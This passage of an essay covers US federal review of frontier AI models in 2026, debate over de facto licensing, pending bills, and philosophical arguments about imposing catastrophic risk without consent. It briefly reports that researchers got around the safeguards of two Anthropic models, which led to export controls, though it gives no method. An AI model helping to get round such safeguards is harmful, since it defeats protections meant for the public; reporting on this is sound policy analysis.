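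The review therefore concerns cybersecurity, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The order also states that its review provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials defined the covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the dangers.

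Within two weeks, the government went beyond asking. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. In *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, Mills (2026) reports that researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards. Mills describes this as the first time the US had applied export controls directly to model weights, the numbers that training produces. The government restored access around the end of the month after negotiating with Anthropic.

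On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and said publicly that the government had requested this. OpenAI launched the model broadly after the administration gave it permission in July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

CNBC then reported that officials were dictating which companies could use the latest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that future rollouts would require explicit approval of the partners. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and told CNBC that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

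Officials finished the framework at the start of August and confirmed this without disclosing anything about its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). They planned to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, when Conner (2026) examined it in *The Many Open Questions*. Officials had also told the government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

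Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from leaks. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the framework, that it covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were exempt. The exemption may help American companies compete with Chinese ones, but it is odd if the aim is to prevent irreversible harm, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

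### Whether voluntary review amounts to licensing

Legally, a developer can still release a frontier model without federal permission. Those who call the system licensing argue that companies can't safely use that freedom. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the government's steps together created a licensing regime, though it concedes that no single step did. After the government forced Anthropic's models off the market, every other developer had reason to treat a request as an order. Industry executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky.

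The claim has support across the political spectrum. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentator at a centre-right think tank wrote that the order had created an involuntary licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew, apparently not even the administration. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took the restrictions on GPT-5.6 to show that the government was making a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

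OpenAI's statement is stronger evidence than the anonymous reports, because the company had little reason to invent a request that delayed its own product. The statement shows that the government influenced one launch, but not that every developer needs approval. Still, the critics seem right about the practical effect on the largest companies. If the government can remove a model after release and has recently done so, a company with billions of dollars at stake will want the government's agreement before release.

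An ordinary licensing system would also have published criteria, reasons for each decision and a way to appeal. Without these, outsiders cannot tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. Transformer accepted in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it called the action against Anthropic arbitrary and suspected retaliation in a dispute over military use of the company's models. The Center for American Progress allows that the action may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could use the same secrecy to favour a political party or a company in which his family had invested. It wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review. Five Democratic senators had already written in August to demand answers about the standards, according to Sen. Gillibrand's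 office in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

Others object to the controls themselves. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model in July that largely caught up with the best American ones, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules". If he is right, holding back one American model might delay a danger by only a few months, though that time could still be useful for fixing vulnerable software.

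### Whether a government that does nothing has accepted the risk

To accept a risk, someone has to know about it, be entitled to stop the activity, and decide to let it go ahead. If a developer reports a catastrophic risk to a government, the government does nothing, and the developer releases the model, the government has not necessarily accepted the risk.

California's Office of Emergency Services can meet only the first of these conditions. It receives developers' risk assessments, but SB 53 gives it no power to forbid a release, so its silence is not a decision to allow one. Even its knowledge of the risk may be poor if the assessments give no probabilities.

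Legislators and governors are in a different position because they could have created a power to refuse releases. Newsom vetoed a ban on unreasonably risky releases, and New York's leaders removed such a ban from a bill they had already passed. They knew that developers would keep making these decisions, and they bear responsibility for allowing it. But although they accepted developers making the decisions, they could not have accepted the particular danger of a model that nobody had built yet. A legislature would also struggle to react in time to a release as quick as GPT-6 Astra's.

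Voters have even less basis for a decision. Under SB 53, incident reports and the risk assessments sent to the state are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the public will get only an anonymised annual summary of incidents. If the public's silence counted as acceptance, people could refuse the risk only by objecting to documents they cannot see.

The claim fits the federal executive best. After June 2026, officials had tested frontier models, seen the results and shown that they could take a model off the market. If they examine a model for 30 days and then tell its developer to go ahead, they have taken part in accepting whatever cyber risk they found, though not a biological risk they never examined. The White House's position that companies alone decide would let officials influence a release without answering for it.

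A government can also be at fault for a risk it never accepted. If it could easily have learned about the danger or given itself the power to prevent it, its failure to do so may be negligent. Such negligence is serious, but it does not mean that anyone gave the developer permission.

### Bills that would require approval

Congress has considered giving officials an explicit power to refuse the release of AI models. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill requiring government testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). By September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block unsafe models, combined with an override of state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The commerce secretary would be able to demand proof that developers were taking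 reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

Mills reported that the American AI Security Act, which would impose mandatory requirements, followed on 18 September. It does not appear among the three serious frontier AI bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, identified on 4 December. All three of those would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who tests the models and what happens if officials do nothing:

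- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with supporters in both parties, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast developers increased their models' capabilities.
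- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would also rely on independent testers but would set no binding federal safety standards.

Federal drafters followed California closely in an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act. The July text defined catastrophic risk using SB 53's thresholds of harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage (Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its penalties for breaking the disclosure rules would have been much larger than California's, at up to $1 million per violation per day (Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

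Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release a model until an official approved it, so someone in government would have to take responsibility for accepting the risk. If officials only had the power to block releases, a developer could proceed when they were slow, short of staff or unsure. But licensing would let a cautious or hostile official keep a useful model off the market by doing nothing. Developers might also challenge a licensing law in court under the First Amendment, which probably protects the algorithms behind their models but probably not the weights.

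None of the three had become law by 4 December, and any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will need to be reintroduced. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Meanwhile, the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, which would restore a check that both California and New York removed from their laws.

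## Moral arguments about exposing people to risk without their consent

A licensing law could give an official the legal authority to accept a risk for everyone, but the people facing the risk would still not have agreed to it. Philosophers disagree about when exposing people to risk without their consent wrongs them. If it always does, nobody may drive a car, because every driver slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die. If it never does, people may do anything with a good enough expected result, such as playing Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger to win a large sum for a hospital.

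Philosophers built most moral theories for acts with known results. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), Sven Ove Hansson compares throwing a brick from a tall building at a person below with throwing it without checking whether anybody is there. The acts differ morally, but it isn't obvious how a probability calculation would express the difference. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015), Barbara Fried points out that no act is certain beforehand to hurt anyone, since even a gun aimed at someone's head may misfire. A moral theory therefore can't deal with harm first and leave risk for later.

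### Rights and compensation

Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked how probable a rights-violating harm must be before imposing the risk of it also violates a person's rights. One answer is to multiply the harm by its probability and forbid the act if the result exceeds some limit. Nozick saw no principled place to set the limit, because in the natural-rights tradition even stealing a penny violates the owner's rights. If a life is valued at $10 million, a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone is an expected loss of one dollar, a hundred times the value of the stolen penny.

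He set out three ways to treat a risky act:

- forbid it and punish anyone who does it, even if it turns out to hurt nobody
- allow it if the person responsible compensates those it actually harms
- allow it if that person compensates everyone who undergoes the risk, harmed or not

Nozick did not think compensation could justify every harmful act. People fear an assault even when they know they would be fully compensated, and those who were afraid but escaped attack would get nothing. Some injuries are beyond compensation, and whoever causes an injury may be unable to pay. But banning every act whose victims have not agreed in advance would also rule out very beneficial acts whose victims nobody can identify beforehand. For risks of death, he suggested that the next best thing to compensating the dead might be to pay everyone at risk, though he expected that calculating and making so many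 payments would be enormously expensive.

Small risks also add up. A single act may be so unlikely to hurt anyone that it causes no fear, but thousands of such acts together would be frightening. Nozick observed that mines and railways endanger passers-by as much as compulsory Russian roulette would if the gun had enough chambers. A society might allow mines and railways because they are valuable enough, and ban the roulette because it is not. Nozick conceded that people living without a government have nobody entitled to make that choice, so even a theory built on individual rights needs someone with the authority to decide for everyone.

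People who ban a risky activity may owe compensation to those they stop. Nozick thought that a society which bans an epileptic from driving must compensate for the disadvantage, because almost everyone drives and life without a car is hard. But he thought residents who stop a factory from using an unusually dangerous process owe its owner nothing. Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, notes that Nozick admitted having no theory of disadvantage, which leaves it unclear which bans require compensation. Still, a company that wants to run a rare and catastrophic risk looks much more like the factory owner than the driver.

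Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) started from harm rather than risk. In her example, a man flips his light switch and, through a series of freak coincidences, badly burns his neighbour. He could not have known this would happen and is not at fault. Thomson argued that he nevertheless infringed the neighbour's claim against being harmed, and that in an objective sense he ought not to have flipped the switch. She had been more lenient about an earlier case, discussed in Zimmerman's *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006), in which turning on a stove accidentally kills a neighbour. She held that turning on the stove was permissible, although one ought not to have caused the death.

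A claim in Thomson's sense can sometimes be overridden. The man may flip the switch if doing so would save five lives and give his neighbour only a minor burn, but not if the burn would disable the neighbour permanently. If there is time, he ought to ask the neighbour to give up the claim first, and he may owe compensation afterwards. On Thomson's view, a person can therefore act permissibly and still owe the victim something.

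A right only against being harmed gives less guidance beforehand, when nobody knows whom an act will hurt, and it gives no grounds for complaint to people who were put at risk but not harmed. Some philosophers therefore defend a right against risk. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, argues against sceptics such as Nozick that a theory of rights can account for risk. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, thinks the puzzles about such a right come from the idea of risk rather than the idea of rights, and distinguishes the probability of a harm from how abnormal it would be for the act to cause it.

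### Risk as a fair exchange

Drivers endanger one another, and most of them benefit from the arrangement. Nozick discusses a suggestion by the legal scholar Charles Fried that people would agree to a pool of "normal" risks, in which each person may endanger others a little and accepts the same from them. Nozick objects that children who die from these risks never get to impose such risks in return. The fact that every adult faced the same danger as a child does little to compensate them.

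Hansson (2003) developed a stricter version of the idea in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* and restates it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that other considerations override this right when the exposure is part of an "equitable social system of risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage. People may exchange different kinds of risk and benefit, so a cyclist exposed to risk from lorries can gain from them because they deliver her food. The system may also have to make up for inequalities caused by illness and disability.

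Hansson's condition explains why ordinary driving is acceptable and Russian roulette is not. It is more demanding than a comparison of total costs and benefits, because each person must gain. A company could endanger people in countries that get little from its product and will never impose a comparable risk in return. Large profits elsewhere would not make that fair to them. It is difficult to decide who should judge whether the system works to someone's advantage, since the person imposing the risk has a reason to say that it does.

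### Judging by chances or by victims

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is right only if it is allowed by a principle that no one could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only for personal reasons, such as what it would do to them, and many people's small complaints cannot together outweigh one person's large complaint. In an example from *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018), a contractualist would save Ann, who has a terminal illness, rather than spare any number of other people a mild headache.

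In *Contractualism and risk imposition* (2008), James Lenman thought contractualism well suited to explaining why people can reasonably accept a risk of some harm that nobody may inflict on them directly. But he found it hard to say what "directly" means here. The traditional answer distinguishes intended harm from harm that is merely foreseen, and it is difficult to show why this distinction should matter so much.

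Contractualists also disagree about whether to judge a risky act by each person's chances beforehand (ex ante) or by what happens to those it harms in the end (ex post). Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view. In his example, which Rüger sets out, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg.
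- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and is certain to fail for 1,000 whose names are already known.

On the ex post view, Vaccine 2 is unacceptable. About 1,000 of the million children will die, and the chance that every child survives, 0.999 multiplied by itself a million times, is effectively zero. A child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg, so doctors should choose Vaccine 1.

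On the ex ante view, the doctors should choose Vaccine 2. Rüger rates full health at 10, life with the paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to each child, and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. Any parent who cared only about their own child would therefore choose Vaccine 2. Even if a child dies, the doctors can truthfully say that they did what was best for that child given what they knew. They could not say this to the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 would certainly fail. Scanlon took the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting Frick.

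Rüger finds Frick's argument seductive but rejects it because of a different example. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one weak and 25 strong, and makes a bystander choose whether he shoots at the weak box or the strong ones. Shooting at the weak box would kill the person inside. Shooting at the strong boxes would disfigure the 25 hostages in them, lowering their quality of life from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that a woman called Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists of both kinds would protect her.

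Suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Letting the villain kill the person in the weak box then has an expected value of 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62, for each hostage, while the other attack has an expected value of about 9.52. On the ex ante view, the bystander should therefore let someone die because nobody can see who it will be. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make this difference, and concludes that contractualists should keep a suitably amended ex post view.

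Bastian Steuwer, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes weakening a complaint only when the harm is objectively a matter of chance, not when people merely don't know who will suffer it. The person in the weak box is already doomed, so that person's complaint would keep its full strength. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist in the physical world. The disagreement matters for unprecedented disasters because their probabilities largely measure what experts don't know. If a machine may contain a hidden flaw that would certainly destroy a city, a probability of 1 in 10 million measures the experts' uncertainty about whether the flaw exists. On Steuwer's view, the residents may then have a much stronger complaint than such a low probability suggests.

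Barbara Fried argues more generally that many contractualist principles add up harms and benefits under another name, and that the rest would forbid nearly everything if applied to ordinary life. The vaccine case supports her first point. When everyone faces the same odds, the option with the best prospects for each child also has the largest expected total, because the total is each child's expected benefit multiplied by a million.

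### One chance in ten million for eight billion people

Suppose an activity gives each of the world's eight billion people a 1 in 10 million chance of dying this year. The expected toll is 8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 800 deaths. It is the same whether people die independently or a single event would kill everyone at once, but the likely results are completely different:

| | Independent deaths | Everyone dies together |
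|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected deaths | 800 | 800 |
| Standard deviation | About 28 | About 2.5 million |
| Chance that nobody dies | Effectively zero | 99.99999% |
| Likely number of deaths | Between 700 and 900 | None, with a tiny chance of 8 billion |

Anyone who counts only expected deaths must treat two risks as equally bad when their expected death tolls are equal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this method rules out extra caution about large disasters. It doesn't even allow someone to prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death to a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths, because the first risk has the higher expected toll (0.001 deaths rather than 0.0005). A utilitarian could avoid this by using a different rule for uncertain outcomes, or by counting what humanity loses beyond the deaths.

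The ex ante contractualist has the same problem, since each person's chance of death is identical in both cases. Dying along with everyone one loves is arguably worse for a person than dying alone, so the complaint against the joint risk would be somewhat stronger. But the contractualist still discounts that complaint to one ten-millionth of its strength and ignores how many people share it.

Ex post contractualism distinguishes the two cases, though perhaps in the wrong direction. Independent risks will almost certainly kill someone, who has a full-strength complaint against the activity, while the joint risk will almost certainly kill nobody. If only practically certain harms count, a small chance of human extinction is easier to justify than 800 scattered deaths. If every possible death counts in full, the theory again forbids driving. Thomson's claim against harm gives a similar result,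 with about 800 infringements from the independent risks and probably none from the joint risk.

Nozick's approach does better at separating the two cases. In both, using the earlier figure of $10 million for a life, whoever imposes the risk would owe each person a dollar in advance, or $8 billion altogether. But nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation after an extinction, so the joint risk would have to be either paid for in advance or banned. Hansson's idea of a fair system also gives a reason to separate the cases, because the exchange that is supposed to make the risk fair can continue after 800 scattered deaths but not after extinction.

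All these calculations depend on the figure of 1 in 10 million being correct. Hansson warns in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that, for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is badly mistaken, and the true risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, then the overall risk is about 1.1 in a million, eleven times the published figure.

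### Substitutes for asking everyone

Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto. One resident could stop all the others from driving through town, and Hansson expects this would produce a society of stalemates. If all eight billion people had to agree, somebody would surely refuse. Defenders of a risky activity therefore tend to look for a substitute for actual agreement. *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982) examines when a risk has been imposed on people and when they have "accepted" or "assumed" it. Its examples include nuclear reactors and biological laboratories.

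People are sometimes said to consent tacitly to a risk by staying near a hazard or using a product. Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts eating saturated fat, which people largely choose, with living near a liquefied natural gas facility, whose dangers society tends to impose. People accept more risk when they choose it, but staying put is poor evidence of choice. The neighbours of a gas terminal or a nuclear plant may not know how dangerous it is, or may be unable to sell their homes and move. If the danger is worldwide, nobody can move away from it, so remaining exposed cannot count as consent.

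Some arguments appeal to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under fair conditions. John Harsanyi and John Rawls both imagined people choosing a social order without knowing their own place in it. If a fifth of a society will be migrant workers, Harsanyi's choosers each assume a 20% chance of becoming one and pick the society with the highest expected well-being. They would accept a 1 in 10 million risk of death for a large enough benefit. Rawls's choosers don't know the probabilities and pick the society whose worst-off members fare best. They might refuse the same risk, unless refusing would leave someone just as badly off, such as a patient who will die without a new treatment.

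Rawls and Harsanyi used their thought experiment to choose between whole societies. Hansson thinks it adds little to the assessment of particular risks, because not knowing one's place in society is quite different from facing a danger in real life. Also, the fact that people would accept a risk does not mean they have accepted it. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim who would probably agree, but must ask a patient who is awake, and accept a refusal. The eight billion people in the example are like the patient who is awake, and their answers would differ. Someone with an incurable disease might welcome a gamble on new medicine that a healthy parent of small children would turn down.

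People can benefit from a risk without having accepted it. The neighbours of a nuclear plant use its electricity, for example, but they may have opposed the plant and had no other supplier. Benefits still matter for fairness, as Hansson's condition recognises. Nozick made a related point about airport noise. He thought it fairest for air passengers to actually pay the homeowners who suffer it, and not merely to gain more than the homeowners lose.

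Nozick also distinguished full compensation, which is just enough to make someone glad afterwards that the act happened, from market compensation, which is the price that person would have negotiated beforehand. A thief who takes a car and leaves its full value in cash has still denied the owner the chance to bargain or refuse.

### People who do not yet exist

Parents normally consent for their children, but nobody has that relationship with people who will live two centuries from now. Those people can still have a complaint once they exist. Thomson describes someone who throws a log onto a highway, and another person later stumbles over it. The thrower would hardly have an excuse if the victim had been born after the log landed.

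Nuclear waste is the standard example of imposing risk on future people, because the generation that uses the electricity leaves behind material that stays dangerous for thousands of years. In her 1993 book *Burying Uncertainty*, Shrader-Frechette argued against burying it permanently and preferred storage that people could monitor and reverse. Reversible storage lets later generations decide what to do with the waste, although it doesn't obtain their consent. The waste is also hard to justify as part of a fair exchange of risks, since future people can't impose risks on the present in return. At most, each generation can pass on enough knowledge and wealth to make up for the dangers it leaves behind.

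Extinction is harder for these theories to address because it would leave no future people to complain. Contractualism allows only personal reasons, and people who never exist have none, so any objection has to come from those alive when the risk begins. A theory that adds up lives can include the future lives that extinction would prevent. If another 80 billion people would otherwise live, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8,800 lives rather than 800. The 800 independent deaths would not involve this additional loss if later births made up for them. But many philosophers deny that failing to create a person is a loss to anyone.

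Legal scholars have applied an approach to AI that doesn't depend on consent. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats extinction caused by AI as a threat to the human right to life, and argues that international law obliges states to regulate the technology. It also relies on the precautionary principle, under which governments may, and often should, act on a reasonable scientific suspicion of danger before they have proof. A government can follow that principle without knowing whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 1,000, but it would still have to decide how much risk to allow once its rules are in place.

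## Political arguments about who may decide for everyone

A government that lets a company run a catastrophic risk decides for citizens who object as well as those who agree. Objectors may protest but may not break into a data centre to stop a release, and they share the danger if they lose the argument. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a state that people tend to obey from one with a right to rule, whose decisions people have a duty to obey and not to obstruct. A state might gain this right by making better decisions than people would make for themselves, or by following a fair procedure. An agency might also get this right from an elected legislature.

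### Better decisions

Raz argues that an authority is normally legitimate over people if following its directives would help them act on the reasons they already have better than judging for themselves would. For example, someone who wants to avoid poisoning but cannot test a medicine's purity does better to follow a regulator's ban. The ban is meant to replace that person's own assessment, because people who obeyed only when they agreed would lose the benefit of the regulator's knowledge.

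Raz's test provides a good argument for expert regulators. Few people could judge whether an AI model would help someone make a pathogen, while specialists with access to confidential tests might judge it well. But the test applies separately to each person and subject, so a virologist who knows more about viruses than the regulator may have no duty to defer to it on that subject. Raz also doubts that any state has authority as broad as it claims.

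Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate only if people can know that it is. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. A regulator of catastrophic risk would struggle to meet it, since a record without catastrophes could be due to skill or luck.

Stephen Darwall objects that good advice doesn't create a right to rule. A client might get richer by following a financial adviser's every instruction, yet the adviser can't demand obedience. Raz could reply that the client is free not to pursue money. But regulators face a similar difficulty, because their expertise doesn't cover whether the benefits are worth the risk. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's test also fails to explain what makes democracies legitimate.

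### A fair procedure

Even if people knew the exact probability of a catastrophe, they would disagree about how much risk to accept. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from such disagreements in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) and argues that a just society must treat its members as equals in a way they can all see. They can't see this in the laws themselves, because they disagree about which laws are just, but they can see it in a procedure that gives everyone an equal say. In his view, anyone who defies the result claims a right to overrule everyone else. Jeremy Waldron defends a similar view, based on a duty to respect other people's opinions equally. A citizen who thinks a risk is reckless could therefore have a duty to go along with it after a fair vote, even if the majority was wrong.

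Estlund (2009), in *On Christiano's The Constitution of Equality*, doubts that fairness is enough to give democracy its authority. Tossing a coin gives everyone equal influence, because nobody has any, but it would be an absurd way to decide whether to build a dangerous reactor. Estlund thinks democracy's authority also depends on its tendency to make good decisions, as long as people with any reasonable outlook can recognise that tendency.

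Estlund considers a proposal to improve decisions by giving college graduates, as the better-informed citizens, extra votes. Christiano would object that other citizens could reasonably doubt whether graduates would treat everyone's interests equally. Estlund thinks the proposal might imply only that graduates have better judgement, and that it fails because reasonable people would dispute even that. The same objection applies to giving a panel of AI researchers the final say over everyone's safety. They would know the most about the models, but people could reasonably suspect that enthusiasm for the technology had affected their judgement.

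In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), Christiano argues that a democratic decision loses its authority when it clearly violates core democratic or liberal rights, such as voting or freedom of conscience, because those rights rest on the same equality that gives the vote its authority. If a legislature barred a single innocent citizen from voting in an election or two, a court could be right to strike down the decision. He also thinks democratic authority weakens when the same minority always loses.

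These limits would stop a majority from silencing people who warn of a danger, and would count against putting every hazardous plant beside the same powerless community. They don't clearly forbid a risk that falls on everyone alike. John Locke held that even a government with its subjects' consent has no power "to destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" them, but accepting a small chance of disaster is not deliberate destruction. Neither Locke nor Christiano gives a probability above which risking everyone's lives violates their rights.

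A minority that loses a vote on taxes can try to reverse the result at the next one, but no later vote could reverse an extinction. That is a reason to require more than a bare majority to accept a risk of irreversible harm, although such a rule would also let a minority deny everyone else a useful technology.

### Delegation from a legislature

Legislators can't inspect every reactor or AI model, so they delegate the work to agencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a democratic view in which an elected assembly has authority in its own right, while the executive and the courts have it as instruments for carrying out and limiting the assembly's decisions. A regulator may then accept a risk on behalf of people who object, provided a democratic law gave it that task. Elected representatives would decide how much danger is tolerable, and experts would judge whether each project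 meets the limit.

If a law only tells an agency to keep risks "acceptable", the agency must also make the value judgement about what is acceptable. The US Supreme Court faced this problem in 1980, in a case about workers' exposure to benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. Congress had told the labor secretary to protect workers' health as far as was "feasible". The court struck down the secretary's new exposure limit because the department had not shown a significant risk at the old one. Justice William Rehnquist agreed with the result but thought the law itself was unconstitutional, because Congress had avoided the hard choice between lives and costs.

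No other justice joined Rehnquist's opinion, and American courts usually allow Congress to delegate in very broad terms. But his demand seems right as a test of legitimacy for catastrophic risk. If legislators never say how much danger they would tolerate, unelected officials make that choice, and voters can't hold legislators responsible for it. A developer that releases a model because no law forbids it has even less claim to delegated authority, since the legislature has given it no task.

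### People outside the country

An American law could meet all these conditions and still leave out most of the people at risk, because only about 4% of the world's population lives in the United States. According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray illustrate this with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. This gives some countries milder weather and others worse storms. Even if every American approved, people in the countries with worse storms would have had no say.

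The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, he explains why electorates are nevertheless based on territory. Neighbours tend to deal with one another often, deeply, predictably and on many matters, so it made sense for them to make rules together. He argues that distance is now a poor guide to who deals with whom in this way.

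Catastrophic risk fits Goodin's 2007 argument better. A farmer in Kenya may never deal with a Californian AI company, and its model may be very unlikely to hurt her, but it could still kill her. Goodin allows that a single unlikely encounter can matter more than many routine ones.

Robert Dahl, who gave the all-affected principle its best-known modern form, thought it was probably the best general rule of inclusion available. But he worried that each issue might need a different electorate and that people with more at stake might deserve more votes. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, compare ways of weighting votes by each person's stake. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* questions whether a principle based on interests supports equal votes. This objection is weaker if a disaster could kill everyone, because people then have a similar stake in preventing it, although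 they may gain very different amounts from the technology.

The practical objection is stronger, since no world electorate exists to vote on an AI model. Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, treats the all-affected principle as a standard for who deserves inclusion, not as a design for institutions. Fung and Gray mention weaker forms of influence, such as a right to speak or a duty on decision-makers to examine the effects on outsiders. A national regulator could adopt both now, and its decisions would be less one-sided, but foreigners would still have no share in the final choice.

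### The unilateralist's curse

If several countries or companies can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one example, twenty countries could each cool the planet with sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead. The problem arises even if all twenty care only about the common good, because their estimates contain errors and a single country that overestimates the benefits can act for everyone.

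Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each of five actors has a 0.1 chance of wrongly going ahead with it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41%. For twenty actors, it is about 88%. For *N* actors who each err with probability *p*, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If all five actors relied on the same flawed test, however, they would tend to make the same mistake, and the chance that at least one goes ahead would be closer to 10%.

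Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which actors make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this:

- **Share evidence and reasoning.** This may remove the disagreement, but it can be dangerous if the evidence itself would help someone build a weapon.
- **Discount one's own optimism.** An actor asks what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In the paper's model, where estimates have a typical error of 1, four actors do best if each goes ahead only when its estimate exceeds 1, and not merely zero.
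- **Defer to a group decision.** Actors keep their own opinions but follow an existing law or a majority vote.

Majority voting works well in the example because at least three of the five actors would have to make the mistake, and the chance of that is only about 0.9%. Giving everyone a veto would make it too easy to block good projects. If each of five actors has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a good project, the chance that at least one does is again 41%. The all-affected principle would therefore work badly if it gave every country a veto.

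Bostrom and colleagues point out that when a danger crosses borders, deferring to national laws only moves the unilateralist's curse to states, because the most permissive country can go ahead. They leave open who should vote. If only those capable of acting may vote, the electorate excludes anyone who considered the project too dangerous and never developed the ability to pursue it. A vote among frontier AI companies would have this flaw and would also exclude the public.

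*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the basic result assumes naive actors. A rational actor would reason that its choice matters only if everybody else holds back, which is evidence that the project is bad. Suppose 15 scientists must each decide whether to publish a paper, and their private impressions are right 75% of the time. If they all follow those impressions, a harmful paper almost certainly appears. If they are rational, each scientist with a favourable impression publishes with a probability of only about 15%, and the chance that a harmful paper appears is about 43%. A majority vote would lower that chance to less than 2%, so even rational actors have good reason to decide together.

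Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often already manage the problem. A researcher can safely propose a doubtful drug because later trials will probably expose its side effects. Armstrong is most concerned about the curse in rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he thinks future AI combines all three.

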